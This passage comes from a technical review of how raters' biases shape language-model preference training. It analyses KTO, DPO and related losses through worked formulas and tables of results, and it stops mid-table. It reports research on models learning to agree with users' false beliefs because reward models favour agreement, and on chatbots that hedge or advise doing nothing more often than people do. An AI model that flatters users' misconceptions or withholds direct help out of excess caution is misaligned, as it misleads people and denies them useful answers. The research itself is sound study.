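Suppose agreeing answers all score 0.1 points higher than correcting ones. That gap corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, a bias few quality checks would catch. With β at 0.1, m₁ is 2.7 times m₀. A model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs would then agree with 40%, and one that agreed with 50% would agree with 73%.

Optimisation makes a model agree with false beliefs more often only if the model already does so sometimes and those answers earn a higher reward. A model that never agreed with them would therefore still never do so after training. By the same formula, if answers that correct the false belief score higher, training makes the model less sycophantic.

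Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the answer with the higher average reward is the one favored by the average log-odds in those comparisons, which may not be the one that wins more often. Suppose there are ten equally common pairings. The agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine of them and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 points lower than the correcting answer's, because the log-odds against it in the tenth pairing are larger than the combined log-odds in its favor in the other nine.

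That average determines the outcome when the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. With a weaker penalty, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, because e^(r/β) grows quickly with r. A few very well written but sycophantic answers could then reverse that outcome.

To see how common the tilt is, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or questions a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection picked sycophantic answers more often as N grew, while on the rest it picked them less often.

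This is good evidence that optimisation follows a reward model's bias, but weaker evidence about raters. A reward model may favour a wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, even if the people who labelled its training data could. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an earlier paper, provides more direct evidence. It analyses human preference data and finds that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views. It also reports that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

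It is unclear why raters do this. They may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when raters wrote the prompt themselves. A correction might also feel like a loss to someone who expected to be right, but nobody has tested that.

The same amplification would apply to any other shift that raters share. If inconsistent raters do give lower harm ratings, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect, amplification would make a model more permissive than the average label in its training data.

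### Would loss-averse raters produce a cautious model?

Loss aversion among raters could explain why chatbots hedge, which is a common complaint. This explanation is an inference, and it depends on what the raters notice.

Suppose a policy can answer a hard question directly or hedge. Raters expect a hedged answer, so it counts as 0. A direct answer is worth 2 points more if it is right and 3 points less if it is wrong, and it is right 70% of the time. The policy can't tell in advance which direct answers are right, so what matters is the average:

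average value of a direct answer = 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 × λ

With no loss aversion, a direct answer is worth 0.5 on average, and training should favour it. With λ at 2.25, a direct answer is worth about −0.6, and training should favour hedging. The switch happens at a λ of about 1.56, so at 1.3 a direct answer would still be worth about 0.2 more than hedging.

If raters miss half of the errors and treat those answers as right, a direct answer pleases them 85% of the time. Its average value is then 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 3 × 2.25 ≈ 0.7, even with strong loss aversion. This is closer to what Hosking and colleagues found, since their crowdworkers overlooked most factual errors, especially in answers with an authoritative tone. Loss aversion would then lead a model to avoid visible faults, such as rudeness or an obvious contradiction, but raters would still reward confident mistakes.

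The reference point could also be a full answer rather than a hedged one. Hedging would then be a loss, and a larger λ would make it less attractive. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault, which fits this second possibility better. Companies also train models to be cautious for safety and legal reasons, so a model's caution is poor evidence about its raters.

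The method for measuring sycophancy would work here too. Researchers could have a model write direct and hedged answers to the same prompts and compare their average rewards. A higher reward for hedging would show that training encourages it, but researchers would need an experiment on the raters to find out whether loss aversion was the cause.

### Are the models themselves loss-averse?

If training passed raters' loss aversion on to models in a general form, it should show up when the models gamble. Marks and Vollberg had nine chatbot models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, for gains and losses from £0.20 to £12. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all below the human average of about 2 in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues.

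None of the formulas the researchers tried fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well. The model took 32% of the gambles that were better than the sure amount and 23% of those that were worse. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the worse gambles. For the two models Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, λ was between 1.07 and 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and between 1.005 and 1.04 for GPT-5 nano.

When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most of the models usually took the sure amount. People do this too, but it isn't loss aversion, because it also happens when no loss is possible.

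The models' ratings of feelings showed the opposite of loss aversion. When asked how good or bad a single outcome would feel, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses at every amount, and the ninth did so above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only halfway to the bottom. When the two closely studied models rated all the outcomes in one list, the difference disappeared for GPT-5 nano, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly than gains.

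Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with no training on human judgments, had the same asymmetry. It rated a £5 gain at about 41 on a scale that ends at 50, and a £5 loss at about −32. This is evidence against the explanation that training inflates how good a gain sounds because raters like cheerful language. Positive words are more common than negative ones in ordinary text, which could be enough to produce the effect. The base model answered an older version of the prompts, so Marks and Vollberg treat its result as preliminary.

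None of this rules out loss aversion in the raters. They judged essays and explanations, not bets, so a model could learn to avoid the things they most disliked without becoming more cautious with money.

### Biases that come from pretraining

During pretraining, before any rater is involved, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of human text, which contains plenty of human bias. A bias in the finished model may therefore have nothing to do with the raters.

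*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) found clear anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions across 11 models, with the lowest rates in two models that reason before they answer. Those results alone don't show whether the anchoring comes from text or from human judgments, since nearly all chatbots are trained on both. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small open models, including GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which learned only from text. Valencia-Clavijo told each model that a roulette wheel had landed on a low or a high number, asked for a percentage, and calculated how likely the model was to give each answer from 0 to 100. A higher number on the wheel usually raised the expected answer, though by very different amounts. Training on text alone is therefore probably enough to produce some anchoring.

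Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) first made the case for later training as a source in *Instructed to Bias*. One of their tests used the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a certain outcome. People who prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 often switch when the chances rise to 80% and 100%, because the $3,000 is then certain. The bias score is the increase in the share of choices for the $3,000 option.

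The original GPT-3 model scored 0.00. A version with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies, scored 0.24, and a later version that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral, a smaller open model, went from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. The researchers also found that tuned models were more likely to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion was. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which adding an inferior option changes the choice between two others.

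Raters seem to be passing on a human weakness here, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI didn't publish everything that changed between the GPT-3 versions. A pretrained model may also score near zero because it doesn't treat the prompt as a choice. In one test, the original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whatever the options were. When pretrained Mistral was first given a few unrelated examples of the question format, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version without examples, so tuning may have revealed a tendency that was already there.

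Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the instruction data of OLMo and T5, two pretrained models that showed different biases after tuning. They tuned each model three times on its own data and three times on the other's, then measured 32 biases in every version. Most of the tests came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 30 biases that includes loss aversion.

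Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause. On a measure of how well groups hold together, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no grouping, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

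Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.10 indicates only weak grouping, and much of the variation had some other cause. Repeating the same tuning with a different random seed noticeably changed some scores. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text they learned from. Most importantly for raters, the experiment swapped example replies, not human preferences, so it doesn't show how much preference labels add.

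### A bias against acting

The best evidence that later training can create a bias comes from research on moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with language models on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies in detail.

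In the first study, 285 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 22 problems. In the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A second study with 474 people used several logically equivalent versions of each dilemma, and a third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The models showed both biases again. People showed no tendency to answer "no" in any of the studies.

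The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Maier attributes the biases to training the chatbot on what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

Loss aversion would predict a preference for doing nothing if people count the harm from acting as a loss and the harm from not acting as a missed gain. But the models probably didn't simply copy their raters' moral choices, because the models were more biased than people and leaned towards "no" when people didn't. Raters might approve of cautious advice they wouldn't follow themselves, or the company might have asked for caution in its guidelines. A small bias in the labels could also have grown during optimisation, in the way Shapira and colleagues describe.

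The Llama comparison can't separate these explanations, because chatbot training combines example replies, preference labels and safety rules. To isolate the raters' effect, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their preference labels contain a known bias.

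## Do training losses based on prospect theory describe raters?

So far, training losses based on prospect theory do not describe raters. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the best-known training method that draws on prospect theory, computes its reference point from two language models rather than from any rater, and by default it weights gains and losses equally, so its good results are not evidence that raters are loss-averse.

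### How KTO turns a click into a training signal

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for data in which someone has marked each answer as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs up or down. It needs no second answer for comparison and no separate reward model. The reward comes from the probabilities that two language models give to the answer:

r = log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

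If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive. If it has made the answer less likely, r is negative. The definition comes from the idealised policy step in RLHF, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β × r = reward − a constant for that prompt

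For a fully trained policy, r therefore ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order as the reward does.

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written, so they set the reference point, z₀, to the average of r over the policy's answers to the prompt. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure in RLHF of how far the policy is from the reference model.

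The power function of prospect theory makes training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces it with the logistic function σ, which is also steepest at the reference point and flattens out on both sides:

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer
v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer

β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The developer chooses the weights λ_D and λ_U, which are both 1 by default. The preference loss is the average of λ_D − v over the desirable answers and λ_U − v over the undesirable ones.

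Minimising this loss makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. If the policy does this bluntly, moving far from the reference model, z₀ also rises and the policy makes no progress. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this forces the policy to learn exactly what makes an answer desirable.

Calculating z₀ exactly would require generating new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of examples, pairs each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, and averages r over these mismatched pairs. The matching answers would give a poor estimate, because people have often picked them for being unusually good or bad. KTO uses the average as z₀ for every example in the batch, or zero if the average is negative.

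### One thumbs-up and one thumbs-down

Suppose a batch has four prompts, and the mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1, 4, −2 and 5. Their average is 2, so z₀ = 2. Let β be 0.1 and both weights 1.

One answer in the batch has a thumbs-up and an r of 5, so the policy is about 150 times as likely as the reference model to write it. If the answer has 200 words, this takes only a 2.5% increase in the probability of each word. The answer's value is σ(0.1 × (5 − 2)) = σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57, so it adds 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 to the preference loss.

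Another answer also has an r of 5 but got a thumbs-down. Its value is σ(0.1 × (2 − 5)) = σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43, so it adds 0.57 to the loss.

An answer at the reference point has a value of 0.5 with either label. The first answer's value is 0.07 higher and the second's is 0.07 lower, so the gain and the loss are equal in size. Training also pushes the log-probabilities of the two answers in opposite directions with equal strength. In prospect theory with the usual median parameters, a gain of 3 would be worth 2.6 and a loss of 3 would be worth −5.9.

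### Where is the rater in this formula?

The rater contributes one thing, the label. Everything else comes from the two models or from the developer.

This is clearest at the first training step, when the policy and the reference model are still identical, so r is 0 for every answer and z₀ is also 0. Every answer is therefore at the reference point, even though raters have already approved of some answers and rejected others.

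The reference point then moves as the policy changes. This movement does not reflect a change in the raters' expectations, because the raters finished their work before training began. It can also be abrupt. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the English spoken informally in Singapore, found that the KL divergence spiked during KTO. Fine-tuning the model on example answers before KTO prevented the spike.

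The formula also has no term for the answer's place on the screen, the previous item in the rater's queue or the rater's experience with chatbots. If a newcomer and a demanding expert both click thumbs-down on the same answer, the two clicks have the same effect. The exact z₀ depends on the prompt, which includes earlier turns of the conversation, so those turns could matter in principle, but the practical estimate uses one number for the whole batch.

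Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that their estimate of the reference point is biased and that a person's would be too, since people give too much weight to answers they have recently judged. This is only an analogy, because a batch contains whichever examples the training program put together, not the last few answers one rater saw.

The weights also differ from the λ of prospect theory. That λ applies to every outcome below the reference point, whereas λ_U applies to every answer with a thumbs-down, whether it is above or below z₀. Setting λ_U to 2.25 makes all thumbs-down clicks count more but doesn't make the curve steeper below z₀ than above it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of weight would match only once training had moved every desirable answer above z₀ and every undesirable one below it. They leave a version that matches throughout training to future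 work.

In any case, they don't recommend weights that favour losses for most uses. Where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, they advise choosing weights so that

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) is between 1 and 1.5

With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, for example, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. After this correction for the unequal numbers, losses count 0.67 to 1 times as much as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the range by trial and error, and they explain it by the task rather than by how raters feel. They suggest that it works because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

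KTO's name is easy to misread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the method by saying that people feel losses more strongly than gains, so a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect on training than a thumbs-up. But it then gives the default weights as 1 and 1, and with those weights a thumbs-down does not have a stronger effect.

### Human-aware losses

KTO belongs to a wider family that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses. A preference loss is in the family if it has the form

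average of a × v(r − average r over a reference distribution) + a constant

Here r is the log-ratio, possibly multiplied by a scaling factor. The function v must be non-decreasing, and a can be any nonzero number and can differ between examples. The reference distribution defines which answers make up the reference point. Only this distribution may depend on the policy or the reference model. In KTO, it consists of the policy's own answers.

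Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, also fits. Its preference loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β × r(preferred) − β × r(rejected))

DPO fits the general form when r is scaled by β, v is log σ, a is −1 and the reference distribution puts all its weight on the rejected answer. The value of the preferred answer then depends on how far its reward is above the rejected answer's.

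This resembles a rater who judges one candidate against the other, but it isn't a finding about raters, because the rejected answer is the reference point in every record, even if the rater read it last and judged it against the preferred one.

DPO's curve is steeper for losses than for gains, as a loss-averse person's would be, but this shape comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which contains no loss aversion. Starting from the reference point, a rise of 2 in the scaled difference adds 0.57 to log σ, while a fall of 2 subtracts 1.43, about 2.5 times as much. A program that uses logistic regression to tell harmless moles from dangerous ones minimises the same function, so the curve's shape is not evidence that raters are loss-averse.

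Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that the family of human-aware losses includes the clipped objective of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Their proof mixes the policy and the reference model in the proportion that makes the average log-ratio zero. The proof is sound, but its reference point comes from algebra rather than from anyone's expectations, which shows how loose the definition of a human-aware loss is.

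They chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms, which programmers design around the limits of a chip. In a footnote, they say they don't claim that a simple loss function is fully aware of human behaviour.

### The tests in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two other methods. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the example answers in the data. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. This is weak evidence that prospect theory explains the gap, because there were only two methods on each side and they differ in many other ways. The simplified PPO used fixed rewards instead of learned ones, +1 for every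 preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one, and it matched DPO on all but the largest model.

KTO matched or beat DPO at these sizes, even though it used the same comparisons split into separate good and bad answers. It also worked well with lopsided data. On a model with 7 billion parameters, KTO still did better than DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers. KTO is therefore attractive for products that collect clicks instead of comparisons.

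To find out which parts of the formula matter, they trained the chatbot model Zephyr on UltraFeedback with different versions of KTO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| DPO's curve (log σ) instead of the S-shape | 42.5 | 43.2 |
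| Straight line instead of the S-shape | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable answers count double (λ_D = 0.5) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable answers count double (λ_D = 2) | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, so the reference point clearly helped in this set-up. But the version closest to human loss aversion, in which undesirable answers count double, lowered scores by 6.5 and 22.1 points. Replacing the S-shape with DPO's curve, which falls more steeply than it rises, lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4. If KTO worked because it copied loss aversion, these last two versions should have done better than the standard one.

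These are single scores without error bars, and the results on other tests were less striking. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 57 and 59 for every version in the table. On TydiQA, a set of questions in many languages, DPO scored higher than standard KTO, 36.5 to 31.2.

KTO's lead of 13.5 points over DPO on GSM8K came from models trained on UltraFeedback. The labels in that dataset come from a language model, so the psychology of human raters can't explain the lead.

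### Comparisons by other researchers

Later comparisons have reached different conclusions about whether KTO is better than DPO. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, compared 17 training methods in over 3,500 runs in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025). They trained models with 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts or to be helpful and harmless, and measured how often the trained models beat the model they started from.

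In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems, using the same software for every method. *Bathys* (2026) describes web-search agents tested on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts.

| Test | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries, larger judge | 57% | 69% |
| Spangher and colleagues, helpful and harmless, larger judge | 59% | 69% |
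| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Li, 7 billion parameters | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| *Bathys*, 9 billion parameters | 57.0% | 49.5% |
| *Bathys*, 27 billion parameters | 66.5% | 63.5% |

Some of these comparisons were not quite fair to KTO. Spangher and colleagues let DPO collect new preferences during training, which may account for part of its lead. Li used the same learning rate for both methods, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend one that is two to ten times higher for KTO. The gap at 7 billion parameters also has no useful error bar, because a software bug made repeated runs identical and Li reran only the smaller models after fixing it. KTO did better in *Bathys*, but its 3-point lead at the larger size amounts to only six questions.

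Li's main finding is that the choice of preference loss makes little difference. None of the 19 alternatives to DPO, including KTO, was significantly better at 1.5 billion parameters, and one was significantly worse. Li estimates that changing the loss function shifts results by about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for changing the model's size.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, reach a similar conclusion. After careful tuning, every method they tried was about as good as DPO or worse. The most important difference was whether a method compares two answers or scores each one separately. They didn't test KTO itself, but one of their methods, APO-Zero, has the same formula as KTO with z₀ fixed at 0 and equal weights.

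These results would be unsurprising if preference losses are engineering tools whose success depends on the data, the size of the model and the settings. If KTO succeeded by describing how people judge text, we might expect its clearest advantage on open-ended answers judged by people, but its wins here come from web searches with checkable answers.

### KTO as a classifier

Why would a reference point help if it isn't the rater's? Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give an explanation without any psychology. They treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down as two classes and train the policy to tell them apart, with the scaled log-ratio R = β × r as the classifier's score. They then prove that

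−log σ(R(up) − R(down)) < −log σ(R(up)) − log σ(−R(down))

The left side is DPO's preference loss, and the right side is the standard loss for a binary classifier. Lowering the right side therefore lowers the upper limit on the left side. A model can learn from separate clicks much of what it would have learned from comparisons.

The limit is loose if both scores are far from zero in the same direction. Suppose the thumbs-up answer scores 3 and the thumbs-down answer scores 1. DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 1.36. If we first subtract 2 from both scores, DPO's loss stays the same, but the classifier's falls to 0.63. Jung and colleagues prove that the best number to subtract is the midpoint between the two scores. In practice, they subtract a running estimate of the midpoint between the average thumbs-up score and the average thumbs-down score.

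This number serves the same purpose as KTO's z₀. Any classifier, including a spam filter, needs a sensible threshold.

In these experiments, GPT-4 judged the trained models. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. The plain classifier also did worse than DPO, but subtracting the midpoint made it much better, and this version beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

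The classifier uses log σ, the same curve that did badly when Ethayarajh and colleagues used it in KTO. The two sets of experiments used different models, data and reference points, so neither curve is best everywhere. But Jung and colleagues show that a method can learn well from clicks without an S-shaped value function.

Experiments with image models offer some support for the S-shape. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to a text-to-image model and tried three curves: one steeper for losses, one steeper for gains, and an S-shaped one, which worked best. They keep the idea of a reference point but say it is unclear whether other assumptions about human behaviour apply. The loss-averse curve did worse than the S-shaped one, which also counts against the idea that copying loss aversion helps.

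### Humanline and the perception of probability

KTO leaves out a second part of prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and give too much weight to rare, extreme outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues justified the omission in 2024 on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model could give.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, bring it back to explain why online training usually gives better results than offline training. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers and receives feedback on them, which is slow and expensive. In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models.

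The distortion formula starts from the chance a of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one, and turns it into a perceived chance:

perceived chance = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

There is no distortion when γ = 1, but γ is below 1 for most people. Liu and colleagues give the example of a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100. A person might treat these chances as 50% and 30%.

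They argue that training should use answers in the proportions that people perceive the model to produce. Answers sampled from the current policy come closer to those proportions than a fixed collection does, which would explain why online training works better. This explanation requires people's perceptions to change as the policy changes, even though nobody is watching it during training.

They then reinterpret clipping, which its inventors designed to keep training stable. PPO and its simpler relative GRPO divide the policy's current probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) by its probability before the latest updates. Once this ratio has moved too far from 1, typically by more than 20%, clipping stops the algorithm from pushing it further.

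Liu and colleagues can't sample from human perception, so they begin their derivation by taking tokens from any source and rejecting those whose ratio falls below a random threshold. The parameter γ controls how random the threshold is. They then add an upper threshold, so that they also reject tokens whose ratio is too high. Finally, they reduce the randomness until both thresholds are fixed. Training ignores tokens whose ratios fall outside the range between them, much as clipping does.

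So clipping is a special case of their method, but this doesn't show that clipping works because it matches human perception. The random thresholds come from distributions with adjustable constants, and different choices of these constants can produce almost any range, so we can't infer anyone's γ from a range that works well in training.

In practice, the developer replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy every few steps, and clips every token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the preference loss. Liu and colleagues added both changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO and trained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions. Without the changes, online training won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as offline training against a strong model. With them, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it was more than six times faster.

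On maths problems, a small model reached 59% accuracy with fully online training, and also when new answers were collected 64 times less often. But the quality of the fixed data matters, as results were clearly worse with the quarter of answers that were least likely under the original model.

The result is useful, but the evidence for the psychological explanation is thin. Most of the improvement came from refreshing the reference model, which doesn't depend on how people distort probabilities. Clipping closed only the remaining gap. A reward model supplied the feedback on instructions, and correctness and formatting determined the rewards in maths. Liu and colleagues concede that human utility seems irrelevant to whether a maths answer is correct, but suggest that perception may still matter because the reasoning is in human language.

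Other work finds similar benefits from clipping without mentioning perception. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model on maths answers up to 32 updates old. Two versions with clipping, which in this case corrects for outdated data, did as well as training on fresh answers, while two without it lost 3.5 to 6.3 points.

Refreshing the reference model also seems to help for technical reasons. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), keeping the reference model fixed lowered one method's score by 13.6 points and another's by 3.6, but made almost no difference to GRPO's. The first two methods use the reference model to set their training targets, while that version of GRPO uses it only in a penalty.

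Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes. They didn't measure the perceived probability of any answer, the value people put on it, or γ. They list this as a limitation and say that measuring such biases over so many possible answers is intractable.

### The best case for the psychological reading

Ethayarajh and colleagues also acknowledge, in discussing KTO, that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and they ask which value functions and reference points would describe people better. They claim that successful preference losses share some features with human judgment, and that this may be part of why those losses work.

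The KTO paper's best evidence comes from human judges. Workers at an annotation company compared answers from Mistral 7B, trained with either KTO or DPO, with the example answers in the dataset. They preferred KTO's answers in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. KTO's lead was larger with human judges, as you might expect if it captured something about people that DPO missed. But the workers only said which answer was more appropriate. They could have preferred KTO's answers for their length, accuracy or tone, which wouldn't require loss aversion.

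The S-shape also helps with noisy human data. Because the curve is nearly flat far from z₀, an answer with a thumbs-up hardly affects training once training has made it extremely unlikely under the policy. If β is 0.1 and the answer lies 50 below z₀, it has less than 3% of the effect of an answer at z₀. Such a label is often a mistake, so ignoring it helps. But it can also be correct and hard to learn from, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may then learn too little. The benefit comes from resistance to errors, and it would be the same if a faulty machine had made them.

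They make a related argument about contradictory labels. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and 60% of raters prefer A while 40% prefer B. With β at 0.1, a policy that fits DPO's loss perfectly would write B more often than A if the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to write B as A. KTO with equal weights would always move the policy towards A.

That is an advantage if the minority made random mistakes. But if a reference point caused the disagreement, KTO reinforces whatever the larger group happened to read first. In the earlier example, raters preferred the warm answer to the accurate one in 57% of comparisons only because most of them had just read something similar. KTO would push the policy towards the warm answer.

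Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone can't show how much people value an answer. Adding 10 points to every answer's reward wouldn't change any comparison, but it could turn every loss into a gain. They offer this as a reason KTO might serve people better than DPO, which is trained only to match preferences. It also means a developer can't find raters' reference points by fitting a better curve to ordinary comparisons. The developer would have to vary what raters expect, collect approvals of the same answers and see which formula predicts them. KTO would need a new term for this test, because its z₀ doesn't depend on what the rater expected.

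## How can the effects be prevented or corrected?

Developers can prevent many of these effects with little effort when they design the rating task. Correcting them afterwards is harder, because it requires either a record of what the rater saw or a judge that can recognise a biased choice from the text.

### Designing the rating task

| Step | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Show candidates in random order and store the order | Position effects | Almost nothing |
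| Store each rater's earlier items, working times and breaks | Sequence effects and tiredness | Storage, and some of the raters' privacy |
| Repeat some items unchanged | Raters with no stable view | 5% to 8% more judgments |
| Give random groups different wordings of the question | Framing effects | Less data per wording |
| Collect a rater's own score before showing a suggestion | Anchors | Raters make less use of good suggestions |
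| Allow ties | Forced guesses | Fewer clear winners |

Recording what a rater saw doesn't prevent these effects, but developers need that record to correct for them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater IDs. With both, even if the IDs are anonymous, a developer could sort each rater's judgments by time and reconstruct most of the queue.

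The evidence on delaying suggestions comes largely from medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Lungren and colleagues (2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI system's findings at the start with radiologists who first recorded a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in other research. Judging first protects people from bad advice, but experts then make less use of advice from a system more accurate than they are.

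That trade-off matters less for training data than for patients, because a developer can keep both the rater's own score and the suggestion and decide later how to combine them. The rater has to give the score before seeing the suggestion, though, or the developer can't separate the two.

If ties are allowed, undecided raters don't have to pick a winner. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey answers change dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option. In training, a tie can count as half a win for each candidate, which pulls the reward margin towards zero. Ties might also reduce position effects, since the imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference came mostly from slight preferences. However, careless raters may call everything a tie.

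Tim Draws and colleagues offer a checklist of 12 questions for people who set up labelling tasks, in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021). The checklist is a useful prompt, but its terms need care. Its example of anchoring is a worker who sees several products that clearly aren't paella pans and then accepts an ordinary saucepan as one. That is a contrast effect, and hiding other people's scores wouldn't prevent it. Its question about loss aversion is about workers who avoid or abandon the task because they fear they won't get paid. That fear could change who does the rating, but it has nothing to do with how raters weigh faults and merits.

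Survey researchers have long used most of these steps. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that collecting preferences is partly a form of survey research, and that current practice falls short of that field's standards, such as the requirement that a question measure what the developer wants to know.

### Changing how people express their preferences

A developer can also try to change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery-van game from Knox's earlier work. People comparing two clips could judge them by total reward or by regret, which is how far the van fell short of the best possible play.

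The researchers taught everyone the game's rewards and then tried three ways of moving people towards one of the rules:

- They displayed each clip's total reward or its regret next to the clip, without telling people to use it.
- They trained people to calculate one of these numbers and gave them feedback on practice comparisons.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for total reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

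The table shows how many choices matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Choices matching total reward | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
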